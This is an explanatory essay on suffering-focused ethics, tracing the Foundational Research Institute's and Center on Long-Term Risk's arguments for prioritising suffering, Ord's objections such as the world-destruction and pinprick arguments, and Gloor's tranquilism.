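# The suffering-focused ethics essays of the Foundational Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk

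## 2013 to 2016: a research institute for reducing suffering and the objections it faced

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. A few of these views value only the prevention of suffering. Most are pluralistic, meaning that their adherents also care about happiness, knowledge or people's life goals but think suffering is especially urgent. From 2013, a small research group called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) developed and defended such views in a series of essays. The best known are Lukas Gloor's "The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics" (2016) and "Tranquilism" (2017).

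FRI worked within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them lean towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. For these members, how suffering compares with happiness affects which projects they judge best.

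The institute grew out of the work of Brian Tomasik, a software engineer at Microsoft who had been posting essays on utilitarianism to his website since 2006. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik ran a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, and he left Microsoft that October. Volunteers did all the work in the first year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, and the institute spent $28,422 in 2014.

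FRI belonged to a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose two predecessor organisations ran FRI's activities in 2015. FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020 and moved from EAF into an independent British charity at the end of 2021. EAF stopped operating in 2025.

In *Our Mission*, an archived page that CLR files under 2016, Lukas Gloor wrote that FRI's purpose was to find out how people today can do most to prevent suffering in the far future, whether in humans, other animals or artificial minds that may one day exist. Gloor worried that technology can multiply harm even while values improve. People treat animals with more sympathy than they did in medieval times, but they harm vastly more of them because of cheaper farming methods and ordinary market demand. The risk of something similar happening on the scale of space colonisation would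 be an s-risk, a risk of astronomical suffering, and Gloor named smarter-than-human AI as the technology most likely to determine whether it happens. The page's ethics are milder than FRI's reputation might suggest. Gloor wrote that extreme suffering "cannot be outweighed easily by large amounts of happiness", but also that "we also value happiness, flourishing, and fulfilling people's life goals", and that FRI would cooperate with people who held other values.

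### Negative utilitarianism and its varieties

The objections that FRI's writers spent the most effort answering were older than the institute. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by Toby Ord, dated 28 February 2013, addressed friends in effective altruism who had told him they were negative utilitarians. Negative utilitarianism is the family of utilitarian theories in which reducing suffering matters more than promoting happiness, or is all that matters. Ord traces the idea to Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no such appeal to increase the happiness of someone already doing well. The philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name in 1958 in a paper attacking the idea.

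Ord sorts the theories by their axiology, that is, by their account of which outcomes are better than which:

- Absolute negative utilitarianism: only suffering counts.
- Lexical negative utilitarianism: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism: there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.
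- Weak negative utilitarianism: happiness can always outweigh suffering, but at an exchange rate that favours suffering.

Ord adds two "practically negative" positions, whose holders weigh happiness and suffering equally in theory and differ from other classical utilitarians only in what they believe about the world. Those who hold the strong version believe that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. The weak version requires only the belief that, in many common cases, relieving suffering is a more effective use of resources than promoting happiness. Ord accepts the weak version and expects that almost every classical utilitarian would. Someone who thinks FRI's ethics are mistaken can therefore still agree with much of its view about what to do.

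Ord opens by claiming that negative utilitarianism has "never been supported by any mainstream philosopher, living or dead". Simon Knutsson (2016), who was writing essays for FRI at the time, replied with a list of counterexamples. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist count themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family", J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of" negative utilitarian, and Clark Wolf, Thomas Metzinger, Ingemar Hedenius and Joseph Mendola all defended similar principles. The list is enough to refute "never", though several of these philosophers hold related views rather than the theory itself. Arrhenius and Bykvist, for instance, give suffering extra weight but reject the absolute form. I think Magnus Vinding makes a more damaging point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). Ord says he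 will attack only the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, not the utilitarian half of the theory. But the asymmetry is the half with plenty of philosophical support, from Epicurus to G. E. Moore and Popper, so the unpopularity of the whole theory is little evidence against the asymmetry.

### The world-destruction argument

Smart's 1958 paper contained what is still the most common objection, which Ord repeats. If the only aim is to minimise suffering, someone able to destroy the world ought to do so, because this would cause much less suffering than it would prevent. Most people want humanity to continue because they see something of positive value in it, and a strict negative utilitarian cannot give that reason.

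Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. Knutsson (2017) made this argument in a draft. The journal *Inquiry* published it in 2019 as "The World Destruction Argument", and a dispute over the draft broke out that year. In one of his cases, the world has become a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. In some situations, only the traditional utilitarian has to approve of the killing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the future left alone would hold 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while killing and replacing everyone would yield 300 of happiness and 150 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 60 to 150, so the traditional utilitarian must approve, but the negative utilitarian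 must refuse because suffering would rise from 40 to 150.

Utilitarians of either kind can reply that such killing would almost never be the best option in practice. Knutsson adds that if only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals, and if all sentient life died, it might evolve again. People who make the objection tend to skip these considerations. Utilitarians can also reply that a good utilitarian should cultivate a character that rules out mass killing, but Knutsson says the act itself would still be right whenever it was optimal. He finds each reply as convincing from one kind of utilitarian as from the other. But he thinks the negative utilitarian has the better position on how bad the killing would be, because people accept killing to prevent something worse (putting down an injured animal, shooting an attacker) more readily than killing to make room for happier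 replacements.

This shows that the two theories are about equally vulnerable to the argument, which counts against using it to choose between them. But it gives people who reject both theories, because both can justify killing everyone, no reason to reconsider. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, still thought the objection serious enough to rebuild negative utilitarianism on a theory of needs to escape it. Knutsson also largely sets aside whether negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight, a question that arises even in cases that involve no killing.

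### Utopia, muzak and the rose thorn

In his indifference argument, Ord imagines a utopia full of love and excitement, with no suffering. Some event threatens to destroy nearly all of this joy and leave the inhabitants with no pleasures beyond muzak and potatoes, an image Ord takes from Derek Parfit. One person can decide whether it happens. Neither outcome contains any suffering, so an absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, which is why Ord calls the theory "devastatingly callous".

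Vinding objects to how the case is worded. Words like "threat" and "lose" lead readers to imagine people who miss what they had, and missing it would be a form of suffering, which the case excludes. He proposes starting from an empty world, with a choice between creating blissful beings and creating perfectly untroubled ones, and doubts that choosing the untroubled ones would be wrong. In support, he cites a 2006 article on status quo bias by Nick Bostrom and Ord himself.

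The point about missing is fair. But the empty-world version replaces the question of what living people would lose with the question of whom to create. Many people who see no need to create happy beings would still think it a disaster for the living to lose their joy, while an absolute negative utilitarian has to be indifferent in both versions. Defending the view requires an independent reason to think that an untroubled state lacks nothing, and Gloor tried to supply one in 2017 with tranquilism.

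Lexical negative utilitarians can escape the indifference argument by letting happiness break ties. Ord's pinprick argument is aimed at them. One inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose already makes up for it. If no happiness can outweigh any suffering, we would be obliged to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick, which would be worse for every inhabitant, including the one who was pricked. Vinding answers that the moment of pain has a victim, whoever undergoes that moment, and that nobody has shown how a pleasant moment elsewhere compensates for the painful one. This position is consistent, but it implies that a person's own judgment that a small pain was well worth it carries no authority, and few people outside the strict camp will accept that.

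Against threshold views Ord uses a different argument, from continuity, which belongs with FRI's later defence of such views.

### Is there a common unit?

Ord doubts that weak negative utilitarianism is meaningful, though it seems like a sensible compromise. To say that suffering matters more than happiness, one must compare equal amounts of each, and there is no obvious natural unit for doing so. Ord can think of only two ways to put them on one scale. If the unit is moral importance, then a unit of happiness matters exactly as much as a unit of suffering by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If the unit is contribution to a person's well-being, the view makes sense but faces the worse-for-everyone argument below.

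Vinding suggests comparing happiness and suffering by felt intensity, a unit that Ord left out. Suffering of a given intensity could then be worse than happiness of the same intensity is good, a view that philosophers such as Jamie Mayerfeld have defended. This view requires that the intensities of happiness and suffering be comparable, and two essays that the Foundational Research Institute published in 2016 cast doubt on that.

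In "Measuring Happiness and Suffering", Knutsson (2016) asks what must be true for a statement like "there is more happiness than suffering in this population" to be factual. Suppose Ben, Chloe and Diana are equally happy, and Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each. Concluding that the group has more happiness than suffering requires computing −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. This sum makes sense only if happiness and suffering lie on a single scale that, like the scale for weight, has a true zero and meaningful ratios and holds across persons. Economists widely reject the idea of such a scale, and philosophers are only somewhat more hopeful.

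The most developed proposal, from Francis Edgeworth and later Torbjörn Tännsjö, takes the smallest perceivable change in pleasure or displeasure as the unit. Knutsson objects that fish cannot report such changes, and that a person who does report one may be judging how bad the new state is, which uses the evaluation the unit was meant to avoid. Someone who distinguishes twice as many steps of displeasure may also perceive finer differences without suffering twice as badly. A brain scanner would not help, because someone must first decide which brain states count as equal.

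The companion essay, "What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?", applies this to ethics. Knutsson (2016) imagines a traditional utilitarian who equates the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide with the joy of a researcher making the discovery of a lifetime. A weak negative utilitarian replies that the joy is far smaller than the misery, and that perhaps no human has ever been happy enough to match such misery. Both could say that they give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, but they disagree about the amounts. If judgements of amount are partly judgements of value, no measurement can settle which of them is "symmetric", and the labels describe people's tendencies to judge the same lives more or less darkly.

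Knutsson argues that this is not a special problem for negative views, because "equal weight" requires a common unit just as much as "more weight" does. He is right, so Ord's charge of incoherence is not a good reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. But if Knutsson's doubts are sound, the familiar claim that suffering deserves more weight than happiness still has no definite meaning until the person using it specifies the units, and this applies to FRI's allies as much as to its critics. Threshold views are less vulnerable to this problem, because someone can say that no amount of happiness makes up for a particular case of torture without having an exchange rate in mind.

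### The trade that everyone wants

Ord regards the worse-for-everyone argument as the main one. People constantly accept some discomfort for the sake of something enjoyable, as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure contribution to each person's own well-being. Under a theory in which happiness counts morally for a tenth as much as suffering, the trade scores 10/10 − 5 = −4 and is forbidden, even though each person would gain 5 units of well-being.

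A milder exchange rate shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. If happiness has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, accepting *s* units of suffering in return for *h* units of happiness benefits a person whenever *h* is greater than *s*, but is morally acceptable only when *wh* is at least *s*. Every trade in which *h* falls between *s* and *s*/*w* is therefore good for the person but morally bad. With *s* = 5 and *w* = 1/10, this is true of any reward between 5 and 50 units.

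Knutsson first disputes the everyday examples. He argues that a healthy person at the gym may not be suffering at all, and that exercise prevents worse suffering later, so even an absolute negative utilitarian can recommend it. His clearest example of really trading suffering for pleasure is someone who lets a medical company make them ill for a day and spends the fee on upgrading decent sparkling wine to champagne. He thinks it reasonable to call that imprudent. Perhaps it is, but Ord's numerical argument does not depend on examples like the gym.

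The better reply concerns where the extra weight enters. Let the 5 and the 10 measure felt intensity, and suppose that happiness of a given intensity does only a tenth as much *for the person* as equally intense suffering does against them. The trade then brings each person 1 unit of well-being and costs 5. It is bad for them and morally bad for that very reason, and the conflict between morality and everyone's interests disappears. Ord's argument therefore strikes only those who agree with classical utilitarians about what is good for a person and add the asymmetry afterwards. (Knutsson also mentions a more drastic way out, which is to deny that anything is good or bad *for* individuals at all.)

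The reply has two problems. First, it implies that all the people who want the trade are mistaken about their own good. Vinding answers that classical utilitarians would likewise have to overrule people who refuse to endure agony for a large enough pleasure, and that in practice both camps would let people choose. Second, and harder to answer, the reply depends on a common scale of felt intensity, and Knutsson concedes that he too finds it unclear how such a scale could exist.

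Tännsjö has also used the argument against prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. If a patient's remaining life holds a surplus of 100, giving extra weight to the sufferings in it may bring the total to −1, and on this view doctors should then let the patient die. Yet prioritarianism is one of the theories Ord recommends as more plausible ways to accommodate negative utilitarian intuitions.

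### Mothers, murder and hospitals

Ord's last objections assume that human lives contain more bad than good on average, as absolute and lexical negative utilitarians must believe. If so, other things being equal, it would be good if one's mother died, and being murdered would be great for the victim. The best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives, so governments should copy North Korea rather than France.

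The healthcare example is the weakest part of the essay. Untreated illness causes suffering, and Knutsson wonders how anyone could calculate that making Swedish hospitals more like North Korean ones would reduce it. Vinding proposes Belgium and the Netherlands as likelier models because of their access to pain relief and legal voluntary euthanasia. On death, both reply that dying early would at most be "less bad" than continued life, and that a negative utilitarian can regard death as a serious harm if they count thwarted preferences or unfinished life projects as bad. Vinding adds that classical utilitarianism has the same implication for anyone whose future holds more suffering than happiness. That is true, but a negative utilitarian who counts only painful experience must accept the implication for nearly everyone, not just for some people.

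### What a pluralist has to answer

Very little of this criticism applies to the position on FRI's mission page. Someone who values happiness for its own sake is not indifferent between utopia and muzak, and someone whose concern is torture and severe depression has no reason to destroy a utopia over a rose thorn, so those two arguments apply only to the strict forms. The world-destruction argument is harder to dismiss, because valuing happiness does not by itself rule out destroying a world in which suffering is judged to predominate. Ruling that out requires a further commitment, such as a right not to be killed, which also answers the murder case. Defenders of the asymmetry such as Popper, Wolf and Mayerfeld have combined it with other values of this sort.

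The puzzle about units and the worse-for-everyone argument do apply to pluralists, since both concern the extra weight given to suffering. A pluralist can treat respect for people's choices as a separate value and let people accept pain in exchange for joy if they are willing. But infants and animals don't make such choices, and anyone deciding for them still has to judge how much joy makes up for a given amount of pain.

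Ord suspects that the wish to give suffering extra weight comes from another source, such as sympathy for the worst off. To test this, he asks readers to choose between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. He suggests that anyone who hesitates was at least partly moved by concern for the badly off. Vinding thinks the test is unfair because readers will assume that happiness relieves the wretched person's misery. His version offers a choice between preventing extreme suffering in an otherwise excellent life and giving wretched people pleasures that relieve none of their misery. He expects most people to prevent the suffering, though neither he nor Ord reports having asked people to make these choices.

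## 2016: four arguments for giving suffering priority

Ord suspected that people want to give suffering extra weight because they sympathise with the worst off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, by Gloor, offers four other grounds for doing so. It came out on 26 August 2016, and the organisation revised it in August 2019. Gloor argues that a good moral theory should have a special concern for suffering at its centre, but he doesn't present a finished theory. Each of the four grounds is an intuition that could support this concern by itself. An intuition here is a fixed point against which people test moral theories, rather than a gut feeling.

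### Making people happy, not making happy people

In the first thought experiment, a traveller has time to visit only one of two planets. On one, 1,000 beings lead miserable lives, and the traveller could give them the means to live happily. The other is empty, and the traveller could create 1,000,000 happy beings there. Gloor expects that many people would choose to help the 1,000.

The preference for existing beings disappears when the new lives would be bad. Most people would let 1,000 happy beings become miserable rather than prevent it by creating 1,000,000 new miserable ones. So future suffering seems to matter as much as present suffering, while the happiness of beings who may never exist seems to matter less. This is the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is strong reason not to create miserable beings but little or no reason to create happy ones. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973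 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, from 1998, applies the idea to preferences. Frustrated preferences make the world worse, but creating a preference and then satisfying it doesn't make the world better. Peter Singer once compared preferences to debts, since it is good to pay off a debt but pointless to take one on just to pay it off. Taken strictly, the view implies that creating a being with a thousand preferences, all of them satisfied, makes the world no better. If even one of those preferences stays unsatisfied, creating the being makes the world worse, however rich its life is otherwise.

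The two-planet example supports much less than this. The traveller who visits the miserable planet relieves suffering but also helps beings who already exist, and may care only about helping existing beings. The choice also shows only that creating happy beings matters less than rescue, so creating them could still have value. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* has a cleaner example: many people are horrified by the suffering on Earth, but few seem horrified that there is no happiness on Mars.

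Gloor's notes cite two critics, including McMahan (2009), who argued in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* that the asymmetry presupposes an ad hoc claim about how good and bad states in a life have value. If a child's future misery is a reason against having the child, why is future joy not a reason in favour? *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores the view that a bad life is worse for a person than not existing, but a good life is not better. This makes the difference precise, but anyone who doubts the asymmetry will probably doubt this view too.

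Neutrality also causes trouble in comparisons. Suppose that adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding a fairly happy child and adding a very happy one are each exactly as good as adding nobody, so they must be as good as each other, although adding the very happy child is plainly better. Gloor concedes the problem in a note. Greaves, the other critic, reports theorems in *Population axiology* proving that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle in certain attractive sets, so every theory must violate at least one attractive principle. The dispute also has practical consequences. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues against every view that permits but does not require creating people with good lives, and suggests that governments should therefore do more to prevent human extinction.

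A defender of suffering's priority can avoid these paradoxes by dropping neutrality, but must then give up Narveson's slogan. On a total view weighted towards suffering, a very happy child and a fairly happy one both add value, and the very happy one adds more. But the weighting must be extreme to give the intuitive answer about the planets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a miserable life scores −10 and a happy one +10, and that happiness has a weight *w*. The rescue is worth 1,000 × (10 + 10*w*), and creating the new beings is worth 1,000,000 × 10*w*. The rescue is worth more only if *w* is below 1/999, and for any *w* above zero a large enough empty planet would reverse the result.

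### A week of torture for forty years of bliss

Gloor's second claim is that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering. In a thought experiment, someone must choose between dying painlessly now and enduring the worst possible torture for a week, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. People who choose to endure torture normally do so for loved ones or a cause. The virtual reality removes those reasons, leaving only the experiences to compare. Gloor takes refusal of the torture and bliss as a sign that even much larger amounts of happiness cannot make up for torture for at least some people.

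The case cannot show that no amount would be enough. Forty years is about 2,087 weeks, so a person who refuses may hold a weak negative view with a steep exchange rate, on which 10,000 weeks would be enough. Fear of the coming week could also explain the refusal.

Some people would accept. Gloor replies that they would be deciding for themselves, and that the person in the middle of the week would beg to reverse the decision. He then uses two cases to separate trades within one life from trades between lives. In the first, you cross painfully hot sand to swim in the sea, and think the swim worth it. In the second, you control a supercomputer that can produce conscious experiences, and could devote 10% of it to moments of walking on hot sand and 90% to moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious that you should. Gloor infers that cravings, a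 taste for adventure and the wish for a meaningful life drive much of our willingness to trade pain for pleasure, and that these reasons no longer apply when one being suffers and another enjoys the pleasure.

This is a good reason not to infer from people's private choices how much pleasure morally outweighs a given pain. But it doesn't support a threshold at torture, because hot sand is only a mild pain. If isolated moments of swimming cannot make up for isolated moments of hot sand, the asymmetry starts far below torture. If they can, the example gives no reason to think torture is different.

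### The continuity argument

Ord argues that any such threshold requires a strange jump. Suppose a million people are in extreme agony, and their pain falls in barely detectable steps until each feels only a pinprick. If the pain at each step is only finitely many times as bad as at the next, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinpricks. With 1,000 steps, each halving the badness, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹, which is enormous but finite. Reducing a million pinpricks to one also divides the badness by a finite number. Some amount of happiness, perhaps one happy year, can outweigh a single pinprick, so a finite amount of happiness can outweigh the original agony.

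Defenders of a threshold can avoid the conclusion in three ways. They can hold that one pain is infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, or that at some point one more pinprick makes things infinitely worse. Or they can hold that the value of happiness has an upper limit, however much of it there is.

*Pessimism about the Future* defends the idea that the badness of pain jumps at some point, using the example of an hour of torture by electric shock. It argues that thinking nothing could counterbalance the hour is as reasonable as thinking something could. Pain becomes agonising somewhere between a sore hangnail and torture, and we don't need to know exactly where, just as we can recognise a bald man without knowing which lost hair made him bald. The analogy supports that point, but losing one hair never matters much, whereas on this view a slightly higher voltage would turn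 a pain that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't.

Dividing the torture over time raises a similar difficulty. Someone who would rather die than endure the hour of torture might accept 3,600 separate seconds of it, scattered across a very long and happy life. A defender can answer that torture consists partly of dread and despair, which take time to develop, so scattered seconds lack some of what makes the hour so bad.

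Effective altruists took the question up again in 2025 and 2026. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) illustrates Ord's steps with hot water. Boiling one person in 200-degree water is torture. Putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and putting 10,000 in water at 199.98 degrees is worse again. Continuing down to 110 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) takes 9,000 steps and ends with 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people in uncomfortably warm water. If every step makes things worse, their combined discomfort is worse than the original torture.

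Bentham's Bulldog adds that we cannot trust our intuitions about such crowds, since people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Vinding (2022) responds in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that we are also subject to "intensity neglect". Harriet Martineau's account of her tumour, quoted in *Pessimism about the Future*, illustrates this second bias. She remembered that she had been in pain but could not recall the sensation. Neither bias settles the dispute, because the argument from hot water depends on its individual steps, which involve small differences that anyone can consider.

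*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* presents a dilemma. If the threshold is a level of intensity, one person just above it matters more than a billion people just below it. If it is a total amount of suffering that lesser pains can add up to, then once the world reaches it, no amount of joy can make up for one more person stepping on a Lego brick. Whether a trade-off between joy and suffering is acceptable could even depend on somebody having broken a leg 10,000 years ago.

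In a reply under the essay, a defender of the threshold denies that suffering just below it feels almost the same as suffering just above it. If you subtract a third from one, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, you can continue for ever without reaching 0.2. Similarly, perhaps, extreme suffering can become steadily milder without ever becoming ordinary suffering. But anyone can cool a bath from 200 degrees to 110 in a finite number of equal steps, so the defender has to say that one of those steps changes the experience enormously. A commenter on the post by Bentham's Bulldog offers some support from biology, noting that dust specks and torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits. That is evidence of a difference between touch and agony, but not of a jump between two neighbouring degrees of pain, still less that such a jump would be infinitely important.

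Bentham's Bulldog, borrowing an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer, also objects that thresholds have odd implications for choices about risk. If *N* is vast, it seems better to save everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe than to take a one-in-*N* chance of preventing one torture. But if people in each of *N* galaxies face this choice and all prevent the stubbed toes, they give up a combined 63% chance of preventing at least one torture. Someone who thinks that no number of stubbed toes is as bad as a torture must either prefer the tiny chance or hold that the right choice here depends on choices in galaxies we cannot affect.

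### Mogensen's route to a threshold

Rejecting the threshold is also difficult. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024) derives one from principles that many people find plausible. Mogensen does not endorse the result, but examines what we would have to give up to avoid it.

His two main premises concern whole lives. First, some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of "lousy" lives, which are only just not worth living. Second, adding any number of good lives to the world makes it worse overall if enough bad lives, even lousy ones, are added with them. He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that a comparison does not depend on people the choice doesn't affect (separability).

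If one tortured life were at least as good as *k* lousy lives, then by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* lousy ones, and ten billion at least as good as ten billion times *k*. This contradicts the first premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives. By the second premise, for any number of good lives added to the world, there is some number of lousy lives that would make the combined addition bad. Adding one tortured life instead of those lousy lives would be even worse. So no number of good lives can compensate for adding one tortured life.

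The proof is valid, but it does not rebut Ord's argument. A series of small steps leads from tortured lives to lousy ones, just as one leads from agony to pinpricks, and this is a reason to reject the first premise. Rejecting it normally means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony.

Another way to resist the argument is to reject the second premise. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory that does this, and Mogensen describes a simple version in which each life has one score for what is deep and important, such as meaning or autonomy, and another for trivial goods and bads. The first score takes priority, so some lives are good enough to justify adding any number of lousy ones. Denying that all populations are comparable helps less, because there would still be a threshold at some number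 of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, and one estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸.

Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of a threshold is that it appears to make extinction desirable. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that a threshold compares terrible lives only with good ones. As with the world-destruction argument, whether extinction would be desirable also depends on how bad killing is and on what would happen to wild animals.

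They also disagree about Omelas, Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, which Gloor cites as an expression of the intuition about torture. Mogensen suggests that readers object to using the child. When he imagines a child in a distant country whose misery does not benefit Omelas, but whose rescue would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels the rescue is worth it. The Center answers that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst suffering. This is a fair objection to the example, but it moves the threshold to experiences that few people can judge from memory.

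### The monks and the euphoric gas

The third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering, so that a contented mind lacks nothing. The essay supports it with a thought experiment in which 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in flawless contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can prevent the collapse, but pressing a button would release a gas that gives the monks extreme euphoria without side effects. They are already satisfied with their lives, so the euphoria would fulfil no ambition. Gloor thinks that pressing the button would be nice but unimportant, and doubts that it could take precedence over relieving even mild suffering elsewhere. In contrast, nobody thinks it unimportant whether 1,000 people go from mild suffering to agony. Gloor developed the intuition into a theory of cravings the following year.

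A critic may suspect status quo bias, the tendency to favour things as they are, and ask whether it would be bad to send the monks back to meditation if they were already euphoric. Gloor admits that people may find the lack of euphoria worse in this version, but answers that the monks would still be perfectly fine. That is true, but people who are fine can still have lost something good.

The comparison with agony is also uneven, because flawless contentment may already be near the top of the scale, so euphoria could add only a little. A fairer test would ask whether it matters to make a neutral experience euphoric. Gloor answers that experiences we call neutral often contain a faint dissatisfaction we have stopped noticing, but that claim needs separate support.

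*The Compensation Question* presents the example of the monks alongside a case from Jamie Mayerfeld, in which society can pay either for anaesthesia during surgery or for a drug that gives happy people pleasure as intense as the pain of the operation. Mayerfeld's case is stronger evidence for giving suffering priority because it stipulates that the pain and pleasure are equally intense. But someone who chooses anaesthesia can still think the drug is worth having, so the case gives little support to the claim that happiness is only the absence of suffering.

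### Diminishing returns

The fourth intuition is that additional happiness and other good things matter less as their quantity grows, while additional suffering matters just as much. Gloor adapts Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any population of ten billion excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In Gloor's version, ten billion people are maximally happy and never suffer. We could multiply their number by a billion, but everyone would then have a lot of mild suffering, a fair amount of moderate suffering and some moments of strong suffering, along with enough happiness to find life worth living.

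Gloor expects that most people would keep the smaller civilisation. Yet many would also welcome doubling it if every life stayed perfect, so they see value in additional happy people. Gloor concludes that this value shrinks as the population grows. The conclusion would be firmer if the larger civilisation contained no suffering, because someone could reject that civilisation for its strong suffering without believing that happiness has diminishing returns.

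A numerical example shows what the intuition would mean if the value of happiness had a ceiling. If the total value of happiness approached 100 without reaching it, and each unit of suffering subtracted one, no amount of happiness could outweigh 100 units of suffering. This threshold comes from the ceiling, which Ord's argument does not rule out, so it requires no jump in the badness of pain. But the 100 units could come from many pinpricks as well as from torture.

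It also has a consequence that Gloor wants to avoid. Suppose that happiness already contributes 99.999, and that a new being would live in bliss apart from one headache that subtracts 0.01. The bliss can add less than 0.001, so creating this nearly perfect life would make the world worse. Gloor suggests in a note that minor suffering within happy lives should never add up to something negative, but that creating extra happy beings along with one being who exists only for a few moments of suffering would still be bad. A theory consistent with both judgements has to take into account whose life contains the suffering, and Gloor gives no formula for this. He admits that diminishing returns are hard to build into a theory without being arbitrary.

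Diminishing returns also violate separability, because the value of having a happy child would depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Parfit thought this absurd. Gloor responds to such worries by doubting that all our moral intuitions must fit a few simple axioms. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. Karnofsky would very much like someone to clean off the dirt, but suspects that enlarging the painting would matter less and less.

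### How the four fit together

Taken strictly, the intuitions give different answers to two basic questions.

| Intuition | Is it good to create a happy being? | Can enough happiness outweigh torture? |
|---|---|---|
| Making people happy, not happy people | No, or hardly | Perhaps, if existing people enjoy it |
| Nothing counterbalances torture | Perhaps | No |
| Happiness is the absence of suffering | No | No |
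| Happiness has diminishing returns | Yes, but less and less | Not beyond a possible ceiling |

The questions are separate. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* points out that someone can think it good to create more happiness and still deny that happiness outweighs intense suffering. This makes the case for priority harder to defeat. If the four intuitions were independent and each had a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 76%.

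The arguments are not fully independent, however. All four rest on judgements about imagined cases, so a general reason to distrust such judgements weakens them all. They also conflict with one another. The argument for diminishing returns relies on people who would welcome twice as many perfect lives, but someone who is neutral about making happy people would not. It also assumes that happiness has positive value, which is false if happiness is only the absence of suffering.

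The arguments also differ in their practical implications, especially for mild suffering. Someone who accepts only the intuition about torture has no reason to think that preventing a thousand mild headaches matters more than giving a thousand people great joy, but someone who thinks happiness is only the absence of suffering would prevent the headaches, unless the joy relieved something worse.

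## 2017: tranquilism, a theory of well-being without positive value

In 2016, the idea that a contented mind lacks nothing rested mainly on the case of the meditating monks. Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) developed this idea into a theory of well-being. The theory is about single moments of experience, not whole lives. According to the theory, a moment is as good as it can be for the person experiencing it if and only if it contains no craving, meaning a consciously felt need to change something about the present experience. Stronger cravings make the moment worse.

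The rival theory is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for someone and only pain is bad. Hedonism's scale runs from negative experiences through a neutral range to positive ones. The tranquilist scale has a perfect state at the top and only worse states below it. To use invented figures, a hedonist might score an hour of agony at −80, quiet contentment at 5 and ecstasy at 90. A tranquilist might also score the agony at −80, but would give contentment and ecstasy both 0, meaning perfect rather than neutral, if neither contained a craving. Ecstasy with a slight craving for more would rank below contentment without one.

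Pleasure still matters as a means. Something nearly always bothers us a little, such as a tight shoe, thirst or a worry, and strong pleasure drives these things out of awareness. Gloor thinks this may be why pleasure looks like the opposite of suffering. But deep meditation, or complete absorption in music or a video game, can do the same without being intensely pleasurable. Gloor cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for the claim that supposedly neutral moments hide a faint dissatisfaction. Metzinger relies on careful introspection, though hedonists also use introspection to support their view.

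### Buddhist and Epicurean sources

Gloor developed some of these ideas with Adriano Mannino between 2011 and 2014, and they later found more elaborate versions in Buddhism. An earlier draft was titled "Buddhist axiology". Gloor takes the view that tranquillity is among the best experiences from Buddhism, and he takes the goal of an undisturbed soul from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who wrote that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. Hundreds of millions of people have grown up with such ideas, so Gloor argues that tranquilism can hardly be inherently counterintuitive.

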